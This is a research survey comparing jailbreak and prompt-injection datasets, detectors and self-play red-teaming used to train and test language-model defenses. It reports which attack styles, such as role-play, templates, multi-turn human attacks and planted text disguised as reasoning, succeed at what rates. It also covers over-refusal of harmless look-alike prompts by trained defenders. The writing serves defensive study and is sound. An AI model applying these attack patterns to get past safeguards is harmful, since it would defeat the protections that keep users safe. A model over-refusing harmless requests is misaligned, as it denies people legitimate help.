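Developers who train on published attacks depend on other people's choices about which attacks to keep. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with replies, along with a smaller test set. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRIDENT-Edge, a training set filtered to keep attacks that succeeded. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) introduced Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which contains only conversations in which people got past a model's defenses. By contrast, Anthropic included the failures when it released its red-team attempts in 2022, and rated how well each attempt worked.

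Two newer collections are for testing. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) selected attacks that succeeded on several models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) chose attacks to cover every category in a classification of jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Use | Target model for selection | Judge for selection | Failed attacks kept? | Harmless contrasts? |
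|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, training set | Training | None | Classifiers that read only the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| WildJailbreak, test set | Testing | The weakest model from each of several families | Automated | Only if they beat at least one of these models | Yes |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Automated | No, but the plain request stays | No |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | Testing, and training attackers | Five defended models | People, usually followed by GPT-4o | No | No |
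| Anthropic's red-team attempts | Training | Anthropic's own models | A rating for every attempt | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak Distillation | Testing | Four small open models | Automated | Only if they beat enough of the four | No |
| MLCommons benchmark | Testing | Twelve models for the requests, three for the attack settings | Language models and people | Yes | No |

Anthropic's format gives developers the most options. Unlike a dataset that contains only successes, it lets them set a threshold for success, estimate how often each kind of attack works, or keep a sample of the failures.

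### What WildJailbreak removes

WildJailbreak's training set includes finished attacks whether or not they succeed. Jiang and colleagues started with about 50,000 harmful requests written by GPT-4. They had GPT-4 and another language model, Mixtral, rewrite these requests as jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics drawn at random from a list. One classifier then removed rewrites that had become harmless, which can happen when a model disguises a request too thoroughly. Another, a natural language inference model, removed rewrites that no longer matched the original request.

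Neither classifier involved running the attack on a chatbot, so an attack could stay in the set even if every chatbot would refuse it. In a test on the chatbot Vicuna-7B, pruning still cut the average number of tries needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46. An attack can fail because the model resists it or because the rewrite no longer asks for anything harmful. A success filter discards both kinds of failure, while WildJailbreak's pruning targets only the faulty rewrites.

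The pruning also introduces errors. The harmfulness classifier's labels matched human labels on 90% of direct requests but only 81% of jailbreak-style prompts, so the training set probably pairs some harmless prompts with refusals and some harmful ones with helpful answers.

Jiang and colleagues built their list of jailbreak tactics only from prompts that had worked on a model. They took flagged prompts from two large collections of real conversations, ran them on Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful reply. A tactic that never worked on Tulu2-7B therefore couldn't enter the list. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in the remaining prompts, and these uses fell into 5,688 clusters. The training set used only the 500 most common clusters, which left out more than 90% of them.

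This filter accounts for some of the gap in one of the paper's comparisons. The prompts from real conversations contained 6.3 tactics each on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection. But the researchers had run the first set on Tulu2-7B to remove simple prompts, and they hadn't done the same to Anthropic's.

The 2,000 harmful prompts in the test set had to pass a stricter filter than the training attacks. Jiang and colleagues selected them from about 12,000 candidates, choosing attacks that succeeded against at least one of the weakest models from several families. Attack success rates on this test will therefore tend to be higher than on a random sample of the training attacks.

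Combining tactics gave more variety than running a single automated attack many times. The researchers gave each method 30 tries per request on Vicuna-7B and measured how often it found one successful attack, two distinct ones, and up to five. AutoDAN, a method that evolves human-written templates, succeeded on 89% of requests in an ordinary test but averaged 19.4% across these five measures. A method that always found one success and never a second would average 20%. PAIR averaged 59.5% and the WildJailbreak method 88.1%. A developer who collected AutoDAN's successes would get many near-copies of the same attack.

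### What each part of WildJailbreak teaches

WildJailbreak has four parts: direct harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, harmless direct requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. To see what each part contributes, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different parts of WildJailbreak, along with 300,000 ordinary examples with refusals removed. The full mixture used 50,000 examples from each part.

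The first three results columns show how often harmful prompts succeeded. HarmBench contains direct requests, and DAN is a family of older, human-written jailbreak templates. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Safety data added | HarmBench | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN templates | Refused jailbreak look-alikes | Refused XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
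| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Direct harmful requests only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Both harmful parts, nothing harmless | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |

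Training on direct harmful requests taught the model to refuse them but gave little protection against jailbreaks. Training only on jailbreaks protected well against similar jailbreaks, but the model still answered about a third of direct harmful requests. A developer who keeps only successful attacks and starts from a model with no earlier safety training, like this version of Llama 2, therefore needs to add the direct requests back.

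Without the harmless look-alikes, training on jailbreaks made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style. This barely showed up on XSTest, where the refusal rate stayed between 6% and 11% in every version. XSTest's prompts are short and direct, so a model can pass it while refusing harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

In this experiment, adding harmless look-alikes to the jailbreaks in the training data weakened protection against WildJailbreak attacks only slightly, raising their success rate from 1.0% to 2.5%. The success rate of DAN templates fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps the look-alikes trained the model to respond to the harmful content, which also appears in the DAN prompts, instead of to the style of the jailbreak. The runs with look-alikes may also have used more safety data in total. A test of simpler jailbreak templates showed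 no such gain from adding look-alikes.

The 1.7% attack success rate for the full mixture overstates the model's general resistance, because the researchers used the same tactics and rewriting method for the training and test sets. The DAN attacks are a better guide to how the model handles attacks from other sources, and 14% of them still worked.

Even 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but combined performance on harmful and harmless prompts exceeded 95% only when the researchers added up to 60,000 safety examples to 150,000 ordinary ones. Training on the full mixture had little effect on general ability. Compared with the model trained without safety data, its score on a conversation test rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and its win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

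### Datasets of successful attacks

To collect Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, Li and colleagues asked experienced red teamers to get harmful answers, over a conversation, from four defended models based on Llama 3 8B. Up to three people attempted each of the 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes. In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that had gone through training to remove it.

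The published results imply about 707 successes, but the public dataset has only 537. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material, including many requests about biological, chemical and computer security, so about a quarter of the successes are missing, including some on the most dangerous topics. They also removed all the models' replies. They suggest using the dataset to train or test language models as attackers, but a developer who wants to train a defender on it would have to write the safe replies.

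The mix of successful attacks depends heavily on the target model. Red teamers labeled each success with its main tactic, and direct requests made up 14% of the successes against one defense and 53% against another. Direct requests may have worked especially well against the second defense, or people may have tried them more often. Telling which would require data that includes failed attempts, as Anthropic's does.

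TRIDENT-Edge avoids one problem with success filters by keeping the original request when a jailbreak fails, instead of deleting it. Wu and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests in the voices of many invented characters. They then rewrote each request using six jailbreak methods and picked one of the six versions at random. If that version got past Llama-3.1-8B, it replaced the original request. Otherwise, the original stayed. This helps preserve the range of topics and leaves some direct requests in the data.

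The final set has 18,773 harmful requests with safe replies. Across seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B trained on this set had an attack success rate 20% lower than the same model trained on WildJailbreak, the best of six other datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the requests and replies also differed. Llama-3.1-8B was also both the target model during filtering and the model later trained on the data, which could favor TRIDENT-Edge. An obvious next experiment is to train on a version that keeps the random rewrite whether or not it works.

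### Choosing attacks for a test

Jailbreak Distillation uses a success filter to choose test prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests and ran existing attack methods on four development models: two Llama models, one Gemma and one OLMo. The simplest rule was to rank the attacks by how many of the four models they jailbroke and take the top 500. Another was to go through the requests in turn, choosing the best remaining attack for each, and a third combined the two.

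The table shows results for single-turn attacks on ten other models. "Requests broken" is the share of the 200 requests for which at least one attack worked on a model, averaged over the ten models. The last column shows how many of the 45 pairs of models the test could clearly tell apart.

| Selection rule | Average success rate | Requests included | Requests broken | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
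| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 39 |
| Most successful attacks | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 32 |
| Best attacks for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 38 |
| One per request, then most successful | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 35 or fewer |

The combined rule distinguished 34 pairs of models. Taking the most successful attacks raised the average success rate by 29 points but hardly changed the share of requests broken, because most of the extra successes were additional ways of breaking the same requests. The resulting test was also worse at distinguishing models, because a prompt that works on nearly every model produces similar results for all of them. Reserving one place for each request fixed most of the coverage problem and lowered average success by only 1.5 points. A developer could use the same rule to build a training set.

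In a wider test of the most successful attacks, 10 of 13 held-out models failed more often than the four development models on average. This is surprising because attacks chosen for beating certain models would normally do worse on others. One likely reason is that Llama 2 7B, a development model that tends to refuse too much, lowered the average. Success on held-out models also rose as Zhang and colleagues added development models and attack methods, and it exceeded the average for tests built with only one.

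Using several development models also seems to reduce the bias against any one model family. Leaving out the Llama or Gemma models and rebuilding the test lowered success rates on other models from the omitted family by at most 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Phang and colleagues had found a much clearer family bias when a single model did the filtering.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues chose attacks to represent all eight categories of an existing classification, and kept the attack prompts whether or not they worked on the models under test. Success still influenced the selection in two ways. They tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. They also tested about 12,000 harmful requests without jailbreaks on 12 models, and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely. Among those, they favored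 requests that most models handled safely, and human reviewers picked the final 24 for each of 11 types of harm.

Every chosen request had therefore drawn an unsafe answer from at least 17% of the screening models. Without a jailbreak, the eight models in the final test gave unsafe answers only 11.1% of the time. These models may have been safer, but some of the drop could be regression to the mean, since the screening would also have selected requests on which the judge made mistakes.

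Jailbreaks raised the rate to 18.7%. Role-play and templates worked 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for an answer in a structured format worked 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules and small changes to the text worked 12% to 15% of the time.

These figures are rough. The automated judge flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labeled set as unsafe. At that error rate, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% on the benchmark, even for perfectly safe models. Its error rate on the benchmark must therefore have been much lower, so the labeled set can't be used to correct the results.

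Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, that the judge may have misread the replies, or that the models may have recognized the style of a jailbreak and refused. The benchmark has no harmless look-alikes to test the last explanation. The version of Llama 2 trained on both harmful parts of WildJailbreak and no harmless data would probably score very well on this kind of test, even though it refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes.

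### Which unseen attacks a trained model resists

A defender can do well on attacks like those in its training data and still fail on others. Markasserithodi and colleagues saw this when they compared their defender trained on attacks discovered by trial and error (the CHASE defender) with one trained on attacks from PAIR (the PAIR defender). Both sets of attacks used rewritten prompts to target weaknesses, so the experiment compares sources of attacks rather than filtered and unfiltered data.

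The table shows the CHASE defender's average StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1, on requests from two collections. PAIR rewrites an attack based on the target's reply, TAP does the same along several branches of attempts, and PAP uses persuasion.

| Attack method | BeaverTails, before and after | JailbreakBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| TAP | 0.58 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.23 |
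| AutoDAN | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.13 |
| PAP | 0.47 → 0.24 | 0.65 → 0.30 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.12 |

The PAIR defender had already seen one of the five attack methods, PAIR, while all five were new to the CHASE defender. The overall reductions of 43.2% for the CHASE defender and 28.6% for the PAIR defender therefore understate the difference on unseen attacks. Excluding PAIR from the average, the CHASE defender's mean score fell by 51%. The PAIR defender did poorly even on TAP, which is closely related to PAIR.

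An unseen method can still use familiar tactics. The CHASE attacker often invented fictional scenes and roles, which are also common in other jailbreaks. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the attacker had found basic elements that many methods share. The defender gained almost nothing against translation attacks, which fits this explanation because translation doesn't rely on such framing. However, a set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks still worked 27.8% of the time, despite their familiar framing.

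Saved attacks are also easier to resist than attacks that adapt to the defender's answers. PAIR attacks saved from earlier work never succeeded against the CHASE defender on JailbreakBench. When PAIR ran directly against the defender on the same benchmark, the defender refused only 11% of its attacks, the same as before training. PAIR's score still fell because the defender's answers became less useful to an attacker. The two tests used different judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that testing on a fixed set of unseen attacks can give a misleading picture of safety.

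The CHASE defender resisted a broader range of attacks, but it also refused many harmless prompts, including 56% of those in XSTest. Its score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in reasoning. Determining whether its training data were better would require comparing the two defenders at the same rate of refusing harmless prompts. Further rounds of attack and training increased the mean reduction to 76% by the third round.

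Training on narrow data sometimes transfers well, as Zheng and colleagues found when they tested ReSI against an unseen multi-turn method. The PAIR defender also improved on average, but that average includes PAIR itself.

Jiang and colleagues found much weaker transfer from a mixture of older public safety data that included DAN templates and Anthropic's collection. Training on the mixture cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 66% to 27%, but WildJailbreak attacks still worked 68% of the time, compared with 71% without it. The model also answered slightly more of HarmBench's direct requests than it did without the mixture. The researchers suspect the quality of the replies was the problem, because much of the data came from comparisons in which the preferred reply was better than the alternative but not necessarily good. Extending refusals to new attacks may also have been easier for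 Zheng and colleagues because they started with models that already had safety training.

Human attackers are a harder test than automated methods. On three of the defended models, Li and colleagues found that people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. People could change their approach over several turns, and about 92% of their successful attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the automated methods used a single turn and some had access to the model's internals.

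Two of these studies tested a defense called RR. Zhang and colleagues selected attacks that had beaten several models, and these worked only 7% of the time on an RR version of Llama 3, although the paper also states that the rate exceeded 60% for every model in its wider test of 13. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the six automated methods together succeeded on 8.3% of requests to the RR model, while people succeeded on 51.7%. A developer who filtered only the automated attacks for success would have found few examples to train on, even though the model was still vulnerable.

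## How filtered data ages and what repeated updating does

A success filter keeps the attacks that beat one model at one time. The model and its attackers then change, while the dataset stays the same. The dataset becomes *stale* as the attacks that beat the old target model overlap less with those that beat a later model.

The overlap between the saved attacks and those that beat a later model can shrink in two ways. The later model may resist some of the saved attacks. It may also be vulnerable to attacks that were never in the set, either because nobody had thought of them or because the old target resisted them and the filter removed them.

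Suppose the developer in the invented example runs the 139 saved attacks on a model released a year later, and 20 of them work. The developer then searches for new attacks and finds 80 that work on the new model, of which 16 belong to families in the saved set. So 14% of the saved attacks still work, and the set covers 20% of the known current weaknesses. The 14% figure overstates how much the set has aged, because only about 39% of the saved attacks would have worked again even on the original model.

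Rerunning old attacks takes little compute, and a training set does little harm if most of its attacks have stopped working. Those attacks waste some training time but can help the model keep its resistance. Poor coverage is more serious because training then leaves most of the model's current weaknesses unfixed. It is also harder to detect, since a developer who only reruns the saved attacks will see their success rate fall toward zero and may conclude that the model is safe.

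Computer security has also had this problem. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, note that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years of release. They argue that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. As one option, they suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set based on recent discoveries.

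### A jailbreak detector over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly jailbreak data age by studying a detector that screens prompts for jailbreaks. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted and voted on them. The researchers had archives of the vote counts but no record of actual use, so they simulated it. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, some in proportion to total votes and some in proportion to how fast their votes were rising, and attached a harmful request to each.

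A detector trained on the first month of data and tested on the rest missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. The current detector labeled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels and all the earlier data. When the detectors flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained on human labels also missed 0.3%. The estimate for the fixed detector was uncertain by about two percentage points either way, which is smaller than the 3.9-point gap.

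Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognize most of each week's new ones. This worked much less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. In that case, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when it used human labels. Retraining every two months missed 4.5%, the same as not retraining.

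A test by Piet and colleagues also shows a danger of selecting data. To save computation, they retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when it was retrained on all the prompts and 2.0% when it wasn't retrained. The detector's own labels are probably least reliable on the prompts it is unsure about, so selecting those prompts would concentrate its mistakes, much as a success filter concentrates a judge's.

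The aging in this experiment was fairly mild. The data are from 2023 and cover only single-message, human-written jailbreaks that work with many harmful requests. The website supplied just 76 distinct jailbreaks, so much of the change came from shifts in their popularity. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. They didn't select the jailbreaks by testing them on one target model, so the results show how attack data age in general, not how much faster a filtered set might age.

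Sudden changes are much harder to handle. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were not in its training data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Training the detector on its own labels could make this worse, because it would label most of the new attacks as harmless and then learn from those labels.

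A second system, which judged prompts by their effects instead of their wording, caught 51% and 79% of these attacks. It started with prompts that had received a harmful answer, replaced the request in each with ten other harmful requests, and flagged the prompt if the answers contained at least five kinds of harm. It is a success filter used for alerting developers. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers but only 81.5% of all attempts. Missing failed attempts matters little for this purpose, because developers mainly need to know about new attacks that work.

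### Forgetting, cycling and repetition

Retraining on new attacks can reduce both kinds of staleness, but it can also cause new problems, including forgetting. Training a model to resist new attacks changes the same parameters that let it resist old ones, so its earlier resistance can weaken. A success filter makes this more likely because it excludes attacks the model already resists from the newly collected data, leaving nothing in those data to maintain that resistance.

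Forgetting can make a model cycle between vulnerabilities. Suppose a model is vulnerable to role-play attacks, so the developer trains it on successful ones. In the next round, role-play fails and translation works, so the developer trains it on translation attacks. If this weakens its resistance to role-play, role-play works again in the third round. Each round appears to fix the latest problem, but the model never resists both attacks at once. Testing each new model on the attacks from all earlier rounds, as Kiela and colleagues recommended for Dynabench, would reveal the cycle.

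An automated attacker can also settle on a single strategy. If one kind of attack keeps earning a reward, reinforcement learning makes the attacker produce more of it. The developer then collects thousands of successful attacks that teach the defender little more than the first few did.

These problems can be partly avoided. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single detector on ten kinds of attack, one after another, without resetting it. Its defense success rate averaged 98%, even when the researchers stopped training on each attack as soon as the detector blocked 95% of it. But a detector has a simpler job than a chatbot, and ten known attacks are much easier to handle than a sequence written by an opponent looking for whatever the model has forgotten.

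### When more rounds stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied mathematically whether more rounds keep improving a model. They assume a fixed distribution *D* that contains every case of interest, each with a correct label. The first classifier trains on an initial distribution, *D*₀. In each round, people find the cases in *D* that the latest classifier gets wrong, and the next classifier trains on a mixture of *D*₀ and the errors from all rounds so far. At the end, the classifiers vote on each case.

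If every classifier learned its training distribution perfectly, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote to be correct on every case. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong on any case.

Real classifiers make some mistakes, so the theory allows each one an error rate of up to *ε* on its own training distribution. A short calculation shows why three rounds still help, taking the simplest case in which *D*₀ is the same as *D* and each part of a mixture has equal weight:

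1. The first classifier is wrong on at most *ε* of all cases.
2. The second trains on a mixture that is half *D* and half the first one's errors. Its total error is at most *ε*, so it is wrong on at most 2*ε* of either half. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most *ε* × 2*ε* = 2*ε*² of all cases.
3. The third trains on a mixture of three parts and is wrong on at most 3*ε* of each. It shares at most *ε* × 3*ε* = 3*ε*² with the first classifier and 2*ε* × 3*ε* = 6*ε*² with the second.

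The vote fails only if at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens in at most a fraction 11*ε*² of cases. If *ε* is 1%, that is 0.11%, about a ninth of the error allowed for a single classifier.

Further rounds are not guaranteed to do much better. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three upward, and any weighting of the data or the votes, there are problems on which the vote can still be wrong on at least *ε*²/8 of cases. They attribute this to forgetting. As rounds accumulate, each part of the mixture gets less weight, so a classifier can do badly on one part without much effect on its total error. By the 20th classifier, an equal mixture has 20 parts weighted 5% each. If *ε* is 5%, that classifier could get every case in one part wrong and still meet its target.

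Bad labels make the problem worse. Suppose a share *δ* of the cases, larger than *ε*, have random labels. No classifier can predict those labels, so the same cases keep coming back as errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that these cases take up at least a constant fraction of the training mixture for a number of rounds proportional to *δ*/*ε*. A developer who repeats the filter without removing grading errors could therefore keep training on the same unlearnable examples.

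The developer can get a better guarantee by running the three-round process three times, each time including the errors from the earlier votes, and then taking a vote among the three results. This reduces the error to the order of *ε*³ if the initial distribution is close enough to *D*, but it takes nine rounds of training. The researchers also show that this guarantee can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

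They simulated the simpler process with 100 repeated runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 50 on SNLI. A perfect solution existed in both cases, but the error leveled off above zero. On the images, runs that started well tended to stay ahead, and continuing the poor runs didn't fix them.

The theory describes the worst case, and it applies to a vote among classifiers, whereas a developer usually releases a single updated chatbot. It also keeps *D* fixed, so progress can stall even if attackers invent nothing new. The 20-round NLI experiment showed that more than three rounds can help in practice. Wallace and colleagues stopped that experiment when performance on their validation sets began to level off.

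### Replaying old attacks

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier examples into new training data. *COPA* (2026) applies replay to prompt injections, which it treats as a sequence of tasks. Its goals are for the defender model to resist the attacks it has just trained on, keep its resistance to earlier ones, and resist kinds it has never seen. The replay buffer prioritizes examples that the defender doesn't yet handle correctly.

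Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a similar rule in a system where one language model plays both attacker and defender. If the defender gives a poor answer to an attack, the attack goes into a pool. Each attack in the pool then gets a replay priority of

(1 − *r*) + *c*√(ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r* is the defender's latest reward on that attack, from 0 to 1, *n* is how many times the attack has been replayed, *N* is the number of attacks in the pool, and *c* is a constant. The first term favors attacks the defender still handles badly, and the second favors attacks that have rarely been replayed.

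Replay seems to help. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 5.1% without replay to 2.0% with it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 6.5% to 5.3% for Mistral3-8B. Choosing attacks by the formula also did better on average than the version without the formula.

But the pool also filters attacks by success. After each replay, Wang and colleagues delete the attack if the defender's reward has reached a threshold. This concentrates training on unsolved problems, but if the model later forgets how to resist a deleted attack, that attack can return to the pool only if the attacker finds it again. The formula favors neglected attacks, but only those still in the pool. A developer could avoid this problem by moving solved attacks to an archive and retesting a random sample of them after each update.

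The same system also saves harmful requests for which the *attacker* found no working jailbreak, so that it can retry them. Ordinary filtering would discard these requests, although some may only have needed a better attack.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which stores past successful attacks in a searchable memory outside the model. When a prompt arrives, a small defense model retrieves the two most similar attacks and uses them to write a safety instruction for the chatbot or to block the prompt. Developers can add new attacks to the memory without retraining the chatbot or the defense model, and later training can't erase the old ones.

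In its blocking mode, the system stopped 98.83% of attacks of kinds it had not seen before. The memory still depends on what the developer chooses to save. If it holds only attacks that beat earlier models, a new attack may have no close match, and the defense model then has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Fixed attackers and attackers that keep learning

Self-play updates the attacks continuously by training an attacker and a defender against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training against a fixed set of attacks. Its system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them harder to recognize and harmless ones to make them look dangerous. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request or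 refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

A theoretical argument supports training both the attacker and the defender. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium must therefore answer every prompt safely, at least according to the judge. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and even at one, answers may be unsafe where the judge is wrong.

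The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The fixed-attack versions trained only as defenders. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability. The first three results columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the fourth shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instruction-following.

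| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN templates | Harmless look-alikes answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
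| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave better protection than training on fixed attacks on most tests, but it made the model refuse slightly more harmless prompts. Adding ordinary conversations restored the model's general ability but removed some of the protection, and on the DAN templates self-play no longer did better than fixed attacks.

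During training, the defender facing fixed attacks quickly reached an almost perfect safety score on them. Liu and colleagues attribute this score to overfitting, because that defender did worse than the self-play defender on other tests. A developer who compared only training scores would have chosen the defender that generalized less well.

They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. One tactic came to account for 86.3% of its attacks, even when the researchers gave it varied requests to rewrite. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

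Self-play took about 44% to 48% longer than training against fixed attacks and still left serious weaknesses. A multi-turn automated attack succeeded 76% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B and 66% of the time after self-play with ordinary conversations. PAIR's success rate fell more sharply, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The self-play attacker sent only single messages, so self-play didn't train the defender against attacks that develop over a conversation.

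### Training GPT-Red against many defenders

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared three sources of attacks for training a defender. The first was a fixed language model that wrote attacks from instructions. The second was a fixed model that could also try its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third was a model that learned through self-play. The researchers tested each defender on direct prompt injections held out from training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

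During training, the learning attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another. The attacker could have been cycling through the same strategies, so the researchers ran later versions of it against earlier versions of the defender. The later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, which suggests that they kept their old skills while learning new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself.

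The kinds of attack also changed during training. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early. Attacks that disguise planted text as the defender's own reasoning appeared only later and were generally stronger. A dataset collected early would have contained none of these later attacks, no matter how many successful attacks the developer saved.

In early runs, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when both sides were learning. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to find each model's particular weaknesses.

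The researchers examined this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then trying the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Many successful attacks failed on at least some of the other models. These failures show that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. They also fit the evidence from Adversarial NLI that examples selected because they beat one model are partly specific to that model.

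When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT-5 that GPT-Red hadn't trained against, the attacks also worked better on older versions, succeeding up to nearly twice as often. An old attack can therefore become much less effective within a few releases of the same model family. The test can't show whether the newer models had learned to resist those particular attacks or had become harder to fool in general.

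### GPT-5.6 on old and new attacks

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, keeping the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on each test, and 89% on its best.

These results show that resistance learned from weaker attacks can carry over to stronger ones and to unfamiliar tasks, but not that the weaker half makes better training data. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on the weaker half, the stronger half and a random half. The lower scores show that a good deal of vulnerability remained, although even a perfectly robust model might not have scored 100%, because some test items were ambiguous or wrongly graded.

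The contrast between old and new attacks was sharper. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set of prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 competition. The automated grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red write new attacks for the competition's scenarios, testing them on GPT-5.6 and revising them as it went. Just under 4% of these attempts succeeded.

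The old attacks could no longer reveal any weakness in GPT-5.6, even though weaknesses remained in the same scenarios. The rate was 4%, but an attacker who can try many times has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. However, the test left out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products.

The two sets of attacks differ in attacker as well as age, and GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than the people were. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Measuring the effect of age alone would require saving GPT-Red's attacks on an older model and comparing them with new attacks that it wrote for GPT-5.6 with the same number of tries.

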